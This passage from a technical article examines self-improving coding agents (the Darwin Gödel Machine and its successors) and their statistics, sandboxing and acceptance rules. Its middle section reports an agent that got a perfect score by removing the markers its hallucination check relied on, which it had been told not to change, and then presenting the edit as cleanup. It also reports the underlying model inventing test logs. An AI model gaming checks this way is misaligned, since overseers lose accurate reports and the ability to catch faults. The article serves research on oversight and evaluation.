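On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, roughly as much as the DGM. The extra freedom therefore brought no clear advantage in programming, where the DGM's fixed instructions were already suitable. The difference was larger on other tasks. In predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, hyperagents reached a median of 71 per cent on new papers, while the original DGM scored 0. Some of that gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the first agent could not do. A DGM whose instructions the researchers had rewritten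 for the task reached 59 per cent, which was not significantly different from the hyperagents' result in statistical terms.

A further experiment tested whether the editing itself had improved. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and had them improve an agent for grading mathematical proofs while the editing part was kept fixed. After 50 iterations, the best grading agents had a median score of 0.63, while those made by the original editing part still scored 0. Transferring only the editing part gave almost the same result, 0.62.

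The transferred hyperagents had written code to track scores across versions and to store notes about what had worked. The transfer result is better evidence than a higher coding score that a program has become better at making improvements, because the new task was different and the experiment separated the editor from the agent it edited. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that the result does not show that such improvement speeds up or continues without limit. The paper also reports preliminary experiments in which the program edits how it chooses parents, which it cannot do in the main experiments. Ren and colleagues list other successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

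### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to address a fault in the language model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long record of previous work to read, it sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without using the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by the company where several of the researchers worked, describes a case where the model invented a log of successful tests that had never been run. The log stayed in the agent's context, and the agent later treated the tests as passed.

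In a separate run of 150 iterations, the researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this. The agent code added special markers to its record whenever the model really used a tool, so the same markers in the model's own text probably meant that it was imitating a tool call. A check outside the agent searched for these markers, and an agent could score up to 2 points by avoiding imitation and using real tools.

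One agent reached 1.67 with changes that addressed the problem. Its line of descent had improved the records of tool use and tried ways of removing invented results from the text. Another agent reached the full 2 points after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but it no longer had any markers to copy, so the check could not recognize them.

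The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because agents that could see the code cheated in this way more often. Hiding it did not prevent the cheating, because the check depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. EURISKO's H59 had exploited the same kind of weakness. A more reliable check could take its record of tool use from the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs, because the agent cannot edit that record.

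The score did not reveal the problem, because a real solution would also have scored perfectly. According to Sakana AI, the researchers noticed it because the DGM keeps a traceable history of every change, where they could see that the agent had removed the markers. The removal was fairly easy to spot in a short edit, but it would be harder to spot if the same effect came from several changes spread over many generations.

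### Sandboxes and human oversight

All agents ran in sandboxes that kept them from changing the host computer. Zhang and colleagues set time limits, restricted network access and allowed the agents to modify only their own Python code. They also monitored scores and code changes, and did not use the resulting agents for real software development. If something went wrong, they could return to an earlier version in the archive. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents.

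People supervised the experiment and reviewed the changes, but the DGM evaluated new agents and added them to the archive automatically, without a person approving each edit. Its results therefore depended less on human choices during the run than EURISKO's did, but it could also build new agents from one with a bad edit before anyone had reviewed that edit.

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do to other systems, but it does not show whether a high score is genuine. Reviewing the code can show this only if the reviewers understand the change. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make the code too complex for people to follow. They suggest that a future system might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and stop it.

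The researchers released the code and experiment logs, so others can examine the edits or run the program themselves. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository, they warn users that the program executes untrusted code written by a model. They consider openly malicious actions highly unlikely with the models used, but say the code could still behave destructively.

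## How far benchmark gains can be trusted

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses benchmark scores to decide how thoroughly to test a new agent, which agents to build on and which one to report as the best. Each score comes from a limited number of tasks, so it is only an estimate. If an agent would solve a share $p$ of all tasks of a certain kind, and the benchmark is a random sample of $n$ of them, the standard error of its score is

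$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The DGM tests agents on SWE-bench in three stages, with 10, 60 and 200 tasks. For an agent that solves half of all tasks, the standard error of its score is about 16 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6.5 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. Roughly two thirds of scores land within one standard error of the agent's true success rate, $p$.

On Polyglot, a child agent must solve at least 5 of its first 10 tasks to get a longer test. An agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent fails to do so 38 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of only 30 per cent succeeds 15 per cent of the time.

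Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks, because a language model doesn't always give the same output. From the DGM's released logs, He estimates this variation at about 2.3 points for one evaluation on SWE-bench. This variation matters for deciding which of two agents is better on those tasks, but predictions of how either would do on other software are subject to the larger sampling error.

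### The best of many agents

The highest score among many agents is usually due partly to luck. Suppose 40 agents, about as many as the DGM's SWE-bench run added to its archive, all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and chance affects each score independently. The top score will average about 64 per cent on 60 tasks and about 58 per cent on 200 tasks.

The bias is smaller if all the agents face the same tasks, since an easy set raises all their scores. Even if the only variation were the 2.3 points between runs, the best-scoring of 40 equal agents would still look about 5 points better than it is.

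Picking the program with the highest score tends to overstate how good it is. Testing that program again on new tasks removes this bias. The bias probably explains some of the fall in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot score, from 38.0 per cent during the run to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark.

### The price of caution

Suppose the old version solves 50 per cent of $n$ tasks and the new version solves 55 per cent of another $n$. The difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which passes a worthless change at most one time in 20, requires the gain to exceed 1.645 standard errors. That takes

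$$n = 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1.645}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 540$$

tasks per version. SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

A run with 80 proposals needs a stricter test. If all 80 were worthless, about four would pass at the 5 per cent level. To keep the chance of accepting even one worthless proposal below 5 per cent, a designer can divide the 5 per cent equally among the 80 proposals. Each gain then has to exceed 3.23 standard errors, which takes about 2,080 tasks per version. At the 2025 run's price of about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, testing 80 versions on 2,080 tasks each would cost nearly $1 million, more than 40 times the cost of the whole run.

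Running both versions on the same tasks is cheaper, because only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. He reports that a typical DGM edit repairs about 7 tasks and breaks about 6 out of 58. At that rate of change, the numbers fall by more than half:

| Tasks needed for a 5-point gain to count | One comparison | 80 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | 540 | 2,080 |
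| Same tasks for both versions | 240 | 930 |

These figures are for an observed gain of 5 points. If the true gain is 5 points, the observed gain will be smaller about half the time, and the test will miss the improvement in those cases. If the two versions are tested on separate tasks, detecting four out of five such improvements in a single comparison takes about 1,240 tasks per version.

A designer can also save money by running a strict test only once, at the end of the search. If the search stays in a sandbox and only the final agent goes into use, one careful test on new tasks can show whether that agent beats the initial agent. Strictly testing every edit would have rejected the two low-scoring ancestors of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent.

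### Does a failed task steer the edit?

Even a real gain does not show how the program found it. The DGM bases most edits on a failed task, which suggests that the edits are repairs. An October 2026 analysis by He used the released logs to test whether the failed task steers the edit towards a fix for that task.

The test depends on the DGM picking the failed task at random. If the failure doesn't influence the edit, the new agent should solve that task no more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked a similar question in 1943 when they tested whether bacterial mutations arise in response to a virus or regardless of it.

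For each edit, let $q$ be the share of the parent's failures that the new agent solves, among those it attempted. If it solves 4 out of 40, $q$ is 0.1, and a failure picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being one of the four. He sets $Z = 1 - q$ if the edit repaired the failure shown and $Z = -q$ if it didn't, so $Z$ averages zero when the failure has no influence. He then multiplies over all the edits $m$:

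$$\prod_m (1 + \lambda Z_m)$$

and averages the result over 20 values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The product is like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and repeatedly bets that the edit will repair the failure shown. If the failure has no influence, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. Reaching 20 would therefore count as evidence at the 5 per cent level. The logs gave 0.15.

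He could test 145 edits from six runs. Twelve repaired the failure that had prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3 per cent for the failures that prompted the edits and 11.6 per cent for the parent's other failures. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 edits solved the task that had prompted it. He also checked whether edits helped more with other tasks in the same programming language or software project, and found no detectable effect.

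The test could have missed a small effect. He estimates that it would detect a 10-point advantage 96 per cent of the time and a 6-point advantage 72 per cent. The result also doesn't show that the edits were useless. If one fault causes all of an agent's failures, an edit that removes it helps with all of them equally, so no steering shows up in the test.

The DGM's design may explain the result, because the diagnosis has to be general and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting a whole file.

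### How scores can rise without directed edits

In the main SWE-bench run, the score rose by an average of 1.1 points per edit, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Over 39 edits, that average is compatible with no effect, although the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

Selection could account for this. In a simulation of the run, He used edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied by about 6 points, and chose parents by the DGM's rules. The median best score across simulations was 51 per cent. When He simulated the version without an archive, the median was 24 per cent, close to the 23 per cent that version scored in the real run.

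The simulated rise is partly luck in testing, but much of it can be real, because some random edits help and the program builds on them. The spread of effects used in the simulation came from the same logs, so the simulation shows only that selection among undirected edits is enough to produce such scores. The actual edits may still have been better than random in ways the test cannot detect.

He also ran an experiment in which feedback did steer the edits. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. With the revised instructions, it answered that question correctly 52 per cent of the time and the other questions it had failed 27 per cent of the time. But its overall score fell by 19 points on average, and only 4 of the 27 revisions scored higher than the original instructions.

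Much of the damage came from revisions that rewrote a line about the length and format of answers. In a later experiment, He put this line where the model could not edit it, and the same model's revisions of clean instructions lowered the score by at most about one point on average. When He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average, because removing one rule could correct many answers. An edit can therefore fix the failure it targets and still make the agent worse, unless many failures share the same cause.

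### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. He found that in the main SWE-bench run, edits by higher-scoring agents did not raise scores more than edits by lower-scoring ones. But the share of self-editing attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43 per cent in the first half of the run to 55 per cent in the second, while with a fixed editor it fell from 42 to 23 per cent.

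The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) drops this assumption and uses a different measure. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, while a weaker agent may start a line that does much better. For example, an agent might solve many tasks with code so tangled that its descendants keep breaking it.

HGM judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, is the score that the best member of the clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

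$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the final clade of agent $a$, and $U(a')$ is the true success rate of a member. Since the program can't know this in advance, it estimates CMP by adding up all the test results in the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved in the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade}}$$

In an invented example, agents A and B each have two children:

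| Agent | Own result | Both children together | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 24 of 80 | 54/140 = 39% |
| B | 24 of 60 | 48 of 80 | 72/140 = 51% |

The DGM would favour A as the next parent, and HGM would favour B. HGM draws a random value for each agent from a distribution around its estimate and edits the agent with the highest draw, which is not always the one with the highest estimate. The distribution is wide when the agent's clade has few test results, so agents with little-tested clades can still be chosen.

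HGM also tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing a weak one at any point. In the published experiments, it creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no more than the number of tests so far raised to the power 0.6. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

The estimate has two weaknesses. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimated CMP is its own score. CMP also depends on the best descendant, while the estimate is an average, so several bad children can lower the estimate even when one child is excellent. HGM reduces the second problem by giving more tests to agents that do well, which increases their weight in the average.

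Wang and colleagues compared the estimates with the best scores that each agent's descendants reached. They left the best descendant's branch out of the estimate so that its results could not help predict its own score. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM's estimate and 0.29 for the DGM's measure, an agent's own score. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, they are 0.51 and 0.41, so much of HGM's advantage on SWE-bench comes from clades with many tests. On Polyglot, HGM's estimate was clearly better with or without the weighting.

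### The claim to simulate a Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also prove that a program that knew every agent's exact CMP could act as a Gödel machine. The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- only the final agent's score counts, and the machine earns nothing before then;
- an agent can take any task again under the same conditions;
- the machine knows its utility function completely, and its proofs cost nothing;
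- each self-modification uses one unit of a known, limited budget.

At each step, this machine continues with either the present agent or its new child, and it can never return to an agent it has given up. The value of choosing an agent is therefore the expected score of the final agent that will come from it, which in this setting is its CMP. Choosing the agent with the higher CMP is the best decision and the one the machine's proofs would support.

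The original Gödel machine has only one life, and its optimality theorem takes into account the time spent searching for proofs. The assumptions of Wang and colleagues' theorem remove both difficulties. Their theorem also requires exact values of CMP, and they do not show how far a program that uses estimates can go wrong. The theorem therefore gives HGM no guarantee, but it does give a reason to estimate CMP instead of relying on an agent's own score.

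### What HGM achieved

Wang and colleagues started HGM, the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) from the same agent and allowed each up to 800 tests. SICA always edits the best agent so far.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | stopped by repeated errors | 25.4% | 572 |
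| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks, which could easily be chance. The reduction in processor time is much larger, partly because HGM runs many tests and edits at once.

Running tests in parallel also caused a bias. Many agents solved all of their first ten tasks, but their success rates then dropped quickly. Wang and colleagues explain that easy tasks finish sooner, so an agent's earliest results come mostly from easy tasks. After about 50 tests, the bias had almost disappeared. HGM also safeguards its final choice by comparing agents at a chosen percentile of the range that their true scores probably lie in. With a low percentile, an agent that solved 48 of 60 tasks beats one that solved 9 of 10.

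In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, but the program had used those same tasks to choose the agent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that were not used in the search, the rate rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent. This gain of 11 tasks is encouraging but borderline, even when the agents are compared task by task.

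The paper's claim of "human-level" design rests on results from all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. HGM's agent solved 57.3 per cent with GPT-5, and the best officially checked agent designed by people solved 56.7 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of two tasks. The comparison is fairer when both designs use the same language model. With GPT-5 mini, HGM's agent solved 49.0 per cent and the human-designed agent solved 47.6 per cent. This supports the claim that the two designs are about equally good.

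### Comparing several failures

HGM still bases each edit on a single failure, which may be peculiar to one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search and adds two ways of making an edit. The agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or compare its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task.

Suppose a failed task depends on eight parts of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random finds the fault one time in eight. If a second failure has the same cause and shares only three of those parts with the first, picking from those three raises the chance to one in three. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, but it assumes that the comparison is sound. If the two tasks failed for different reasons, the parts they share may all be working.

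On Polyglot, their system raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small language model, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. Sampling error cannot explain a gain of 42 points. The resulting agent code reached 96.9 per cent with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores show that the agent improved on the benchmark, but He's comparison of repair rates would be a more direct test of whether the extra evidence guides the edits. That comparison would require the program to choose the failures at random.

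### An error budget for the whole run

None of these systems limits the chance of accepting a bad change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test and sets a limit, $\delta$, on the chance that, over the whole run, the Statistical Gödel Machine accepts even one change that brings no improvement.

The program can use any method to find a candidate. It then freezes the candidate, reserves part of the error budget and compares the candidate with the current version on newly drawn tasks. Attempt number $k$ receives the share $\alpha_k$, and a failed attempt uses up its share too. One way to divide the budget is

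$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the run lasts. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. If each test passes a worthless candidate with a probability of at most $\alpha_k$, then

$$P(\text{at least one mistake}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta$$

The attempts don't have to be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it. The program must not change the candidate once it has access to the test tasks, and it must put into use the same version that passed. If the utility function also stays the same throughout, the probability that all accepted changes are improvements is at least $1 - \delta$.

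The guarantee becomes more expensive as the shares shrink. For scores between 0 and 1 and a true gain of $\mu$, one simple test accepts the change with a probability of at least $1 - \beta$ if the number of tasks exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

To have an 80 per cent chance of accepting a gain of 5 points, a test needs about 8,100 tasks at the first attempt and 13,100 at the tenth. These figures come from a worst-case formula, so better tests need fewer tasks.

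Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that chose settings for calculating integrals. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 proposals each time. When the program accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5 per cent of the runs included at least one mistake, compared with none under the error budget. The error budget also raised the final success rate from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it required about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that gave every attempt its own 5 per cent level also led to no mistakes and used slightly fewer evaluations than the error budget.

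In simulations with noisier evidence, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from between 3 and 4 per cent under the simpler rule to about 0.2 per cent. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, so preventing them did little to protect performance. The budget also made the program miss real improvements. When even the strongest improvements were fairly small, the program accepted about 0.3 real improvements per run with the budget, compared with 1.3 under the simpler rule.

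The method has also worked on an actual learning system, though the test covered only two attempts. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested each candidate on 25,000 images drawn at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. The first candidate was 11.9 points better and passed. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on the new draws, so the program kept the first. Wu and colleagues no longer count some positive results from earlier experiments as certified, because the evidence did not meet the required standard.

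The guarantee covers only the chosen measure on the chosen kind of task. A classifier that passes on a fixed pool of images is probably better on that pool but may not be on other images. Likewise, a certificate based on 500 programming tasks would not cover other software. An accepted change could also cause damage that the measure doesn't count, and it might block a better change later, which Schmidhuber's target theorem would have taken into account.

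The program may also stop improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if the shares add up to a finite budget and the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed limit, the program will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. The proof gives no useful estimate of when it will stop accepting them.

### Limiting what the program can become

Another limit concerns the range of programs a system can become. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that learn from examples to give yes-or-no answers. A system that can represent more rules can fit its examples better, but the rule it picks may then fail on new examples.

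A standard measure of this capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples for which the system can reproduce every possible pattern of answers. For instance, rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d + 1$. A rule of degree 19 can therefore fit any answers to 20 different examples, even answers chosen by coin toss.

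Suppose a program fits a polynomial to a set of examples and may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit. If nothing limits the degree, no fixed number of examples is enough to ensure that a good fit will carry over to new ones, even if the program can prove that each increase improves the fit.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove this as a general boundary. Let $G$ be the set of all rules that the program could reach through its self-modifications. The program keeps its learning guarantee if and only if there is a finite number $K$ such that

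$$\mathrm{VC}(G) \le K$$

If $\mathrm{VC}(G)$ is finite, where $G$ is the set of all rules the program can reach, then with enough examples the program will probably come close to the best rule in $G$, whatever the examples are about. The limit has to apply to the whole set because a program that holds one rule at a time has a VC dimension of 0 at every moment, even if it can move to any rule at all and $\mathrm{VC}(G)$ is therefore infinite.

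They turn this into an acceptance rule with two conditions, the Two-Gate rule. A new version must stay within a family of rules whose VC dimension is at most $K$, and its error rate on a separate validation set must satisfy

$$\hat{R}(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth making, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin for sampling error. For $n$ validation examples and a failure probability of $\delta$, the margin is proportional to

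$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$. If the program starts with an error rate of 50 per cent, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 20 per cent, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the program can accept at most 15 changes.

Unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, the program can use the same validation set for any number of proposals, because the margin already covers every rule in the family. The size of the margin depends on $K$ rather than on the number of attempts. This works only if the designer fixes the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation set.

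The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, that the training and validation examples are separate, and that the program changes one aspect of itself at a time. Because it covers the worst case, a program without a capacity limit may still learn a particular task well, but without a guarantee. A capacity limit doesn't guarantee good results either, since even the best rule in the family may be poor.

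The limit is hard to use for a coding agent. If each version of the agent either solves or fails each task, and its code can be up to 100 kilobytes long, the VC dimension could be as high as about 800,000. At that VC dimension, with 500 validation tasks, the margin for error would be far above 100 per cent, so no change could pass. A designer would have to restrict the agent to a much smaller set of edits to get a useful guarantee.

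The program must also be unable to loosen the rule. Wang, Dorchen and Jin warn that it may have an incentive to raise its own capacity limit, because a higher limit allows a better fit. They require the two conditions either to stay fixed or to change only in ways that keep the same limit. They don't settle how to protect the part that checks such changes. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. A certificate from the old version of that layer doesn't cover a designer's changes to it.

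## One code change judged by the three systems

EURISKO replaced EQUAL with the faster EQ in its own code. A Gödel machine or a Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could make much the same change, so this example is a good test of how the three acceptance rules differ.

EQUAL compares contents and EQ compares objects in memory, so they can disagree about two lists that look identical:

```
(EQUAL (LIST 1 2) (LIST 1 2))    returns T   (true)
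(EQ    (LIST 1 2) (LIST 1 2))    returns NIL (false)
```

Each call to LIST builds a new list, so the two lists have the same contents but different addresses. EQUAL compares the lists element by element. EQ only compares the two addresses, which takes the same short time however long the lists are. The two functions always give the same result for atoms, Lisp's indivisible symbols, because Lisp stores each atom only once.

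### What EURISKO did

EURISKO started with no recorded connection between EQ and EQUAL, and found from examples that EQ was the narrower test. It also had a general heuristic for replacing a function with one that can often do the same job using fewer resources. Lenat reports that EURISKO specialized this heuristic into a rule for Lisp: "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time."

The rule is good advice, but it provides no way to tell when EQ is enough. Most of the replacements of EQUAL with EQ were bugs because Lenat had written the program fairly carefully and usually needed EQUAL where he had used it. EURISKO also tried changing EQ to EQUAL, which was mostly useless.

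EURISKO found a similar pair in APPEND and NCONC, which both join two lists. APPEND copies the first list and leaves the original unchanged, while NCONC saves time by attaching the second list to the original. If A is the list (1 2) and the program uses NCONC to add (3), A becomes (1 2 3), and every other part of the program that uses A gets the longer list. EURISKO put EQ and NCONC into a new category of functions that are fast but dangerous, which Lenat considered a useful concept for Lisp programmers.

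EURISKO's scores could reflect a bad replacement only after the new code had run, and only if the program could trace the harm to its cause. Suppose EURISKO had put EQ into the code that checks whether a new concept has the same definition as an old one. Two identical definitions built separately would then never match, so the program would keep duplicates and waste time on them. The scores of the duplicates and of the heuristics that made them might fall, but the rule that recommended EQ could keep a high score because the check had become faster.

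EURISKO sometimes learned from such mistakes. When it removed conditions joined by AND from code, it often caused errors, because the conditions had to run in a certain order. It then formed a heuristic that removing a condition is likely to work only when the order doesn't matter. A similar rule for EQ would be to use it only when at least one argument is an atom. EURISKO had the concept of atoms by then, but Lenat does not report that it formed this rule.

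### What a Gödel machine would have to prove

Suppose a Gödel machine written in Lisp considers replacing EQUAL with EQ at certain calls in its problem solver. To prove the target theorem, it could start with a lemma, a smaller theorem used in a larger proof. The lemma is that the two functions agree at every affected call $c$:

$$\mathrm{EQ}(a_c, b_c) = \mathrm{EQUAL}(a_c, b_c)$$

Here $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the two arguments of the call. The lemma is easy to prove for a call that compares a slot name with the atom `Worth`, since one argument is always an atom. Some Lisp compilers make this replacement automatically. If a call compares two lists, the machine has to show that they are never separate copies with the same contents, which may require tracing all the code that could have produced them. It can leave such calls unchanged and edit only the ones covered by the lemma.

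If the lemma holds, the change affects only the running time. Suppose that the machine can prove the following invented figures:

- EQUAL takes at least 10 cycles at each affected call, and EQ takes 2;
- the machine will make at least 100,000 of these calls in the rest of its life;
- making the edits takes at most 50,000 cycles.

The change then saves at least

$$100{,}000 \times (10 - 2) - 50{,}000 = 750{,}000 \text{ cycles}$$

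The time already spent looking for the proof doesn't count, because the machine has used it whether or not it makes the change. If only 5,000 calls remained, the edits would save 40,000 cycles but take up to 50,000, so these figures would no longer show a gain.

The machine still has to prove that the extra cycles will bring more reward, and that it would not do better by waiting for another rewrite. This is easier if the edits leave the proof searcher unchanged, because the machine can keep looking for other rewrites as before. If the edits change the searcher, the machine also has to prove that finding future rewrites sooner is an advantage, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

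The lemma is sufficient but not necessary, because Schmidhuber requires higher utility, not unchanged answers. If each wrong answer wasted at most 20,000 cycles, the machine could accept up to 37 of them and still gain, since they would waste at most 37 × 20,000 = 740,000 cycles. It would have to prove both the limit on the number of wrong answers and the limit on the cycles each one wastes. The second limit is needed because a single wrong answer that stopped the program could waste all its remaining time.

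The Gödel machine finishes its proof before it changes anything, so it would avoid most of EURISKO's bugs. But the proof depends on the axioms, and if they were wrong about how Lisp stores atoms, the machine could prove the lemma and still break its own code.

### What a benchmark would catch

The DGM's agents are written in Python, where `==` compares the contents of two objects and `is` checks whether they are the same object. Replacing `==` with `is` can cause a fault that is easy to miss. In 2025, the standard Python interpreter kept a single copy of each whole number from −5 to 256, but usually made a new object for a larger number. A tool that used `is` to check whether it had reached the last line of a file could work on files of up to 256 lines and fail on longer ones.

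The DGM would put the change into a child agent and test it. If the fault caused many tasks to fail, the child would get a low score and rarely become a parent. If the fault left the child unable to edit code, it would never enter the archive.

A rare fault is much more likely to get through. Suppose it changes the result of one task in 1,000, and the test tasks are independent. The chance that it affects none of 200 tasks is

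$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

Zhang and colleagues tested only the strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks. A 60-task test would miss the fault 94 per cent of the time. The DGM would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of triggering it. At the 2025 price, testing one agent on that many tasks would cost about $17,500, compared with about $22,000 for the whole run.

Even if the fault appeared once in 200 tasks, it would lower the score by only half a point. Scores vary by about 2.3 points between runs by chance, according to He's estimate, so nobody would notice the fault from the score alone. An error budget would not solve this, because it limits the chance of accepting a change that brings no gain on average, and a change with a rare fault can still bring an average gain.

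The 82 per cent may also be too high, because the DGM's 200 tasks come from only three Python projects. If the fault appears only in other kinds of software, none of the 200 tasks will reveal it. The agent's descendants will inherit the fault, and testing them on the same tasks is unlikely to reveal it either.

The benchmark score would also barely reflect the benefit. It counts solved tasks, so a faster comparison raises it only if an agent would otherwise run out of time. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model, so a slightly faster comparison makes almost no difference. The DGM would therefore probably keep the child, but the score would give no reason to prefer it to its parent.

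### A useful change without a proof

EURISKO also found a safer way to use EQ, which was to try it first and call EQUAL only if it failed:

```
(OR (EQ x y) (EQUAL x y))
```

This always gives the same answer as EQUAL alone, because an object has the same contents as itself. Lenat did not expect it to save any time, but it did. A small bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Lisp that EURISKO used, made EQUAL much slower than EQ when both arguments were the same object. The bug was fixed immediately, which presumably removed most of the benefit of the extra test.

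EURISKO could accept this change because it could run the new code and time it. It did not need an explanation of why EQUAL was slow. The measurement was correct, but only for that version of Lisp.

A Gödel machine could prove the benefit if its axioms included EQUAL's faulty code. If they specified only that EQUAL takes at most 30 cycles when both arguments are the same object, the machine could not prove that the change was useful, because EQUAL might already be as fast as EQ and the extra test might only waste time. The machine could time a few calls and use `state2theorem` to add the results to a proof, but without axioms that connect those past calls with future ones, it would still miss the improvement.

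The DGM would probably keep this change too, but again without detecting the benefit. It is better at judging changes that affect how many tasks an agent solves, such as the command for replacing one passage of text. No one could have proved in advance that this command would help.

### A change to the judge

Suppose a scoring routine lowers a concept's score if the concept is EQUAL to an older one. If a program replaces EQUAL with EQ, the routine will no longer detect duplicates that were built separately, and their scores will rise even though the program has not found anything new.

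EURISKO would originally have tended to keep this edit, as it kept H59, because higher scores counted in the edit's favour. After Lenat added the protected code, the program could no longer have made the edit if that code included the scoring routine.

In a Gödel machine, the routine might be part of the problem solver. Higher scores for concepts would not count as reward under the machine's current utility function. If time wasted on duplicates reduced its future reward, the target theorem would be false. A machine with true axioms could not prove it, so it would not make the edit.

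A Gödel machine can also accept good changes to the code that judges rewrites. For example, `check()` has to compare the last line of a proof with the form of the target theorem. If it compares them symbol by symbol and the symbols are atoms, EQ is safe there, and the machine might be able to prove that using it is worthwhile. EURISKO protects some of its code and the DGM keeps its scoring code fixed, which blocks harmful edits but also useful ones like this.

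The DGM's agents cannot change the scoring code, but they may be able to change the records it reads. One agent got a perfect score for preventing invented tool calls this way. It replaced the markers that the check looked for with what a code comment called a "structured format". The new format still recorded each tool's name, input and result, so the edit could have looked like ordinary cleanup.

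In that experiment, the researchers tested each agent on only three tasks. Testing on more tasks makes a rare fault in the agent itself more likely to show up, but it would not have exposed this edit, because the edit disabled the check on every task.

### The three systems side by side

| | EURISKO | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | concepts, heuristics, slots and much of its own Lisp code | all its software, including the proof searcher, axioms and utility function | the agent's prompts, tools and control program |
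| What is fixed | a small core of code that Lenat protected later | the hardware and what it controls, such as the clock | foundation models, tasks, scoring, diagnosis step and choice of parents |
| Evidence required | none before a trial; afterwards, scores and Lenat's reviews | a proof of the target theorem | the agent must run and still be able to edit code; its score affects how often it becomes a parent |
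| When harm is detected | after the change has run, if a score falls or a person notices | before the change, if the axioms describe the harm correctly | during tests in a sandbox, if the tasks reveal it, or when a person reviews the code |
| Whether a change can be undone | sometimes, for example by deleting an edited copy of a heuristic | only if the machine can still make another rewrite and prove it useful | yes, by returning to an earlier agent in the archive |
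| What is guaranteed | nothing | higher expected utility than continuing to search, if the axioms are true | nothing; the score is an estimate for similar tasks |
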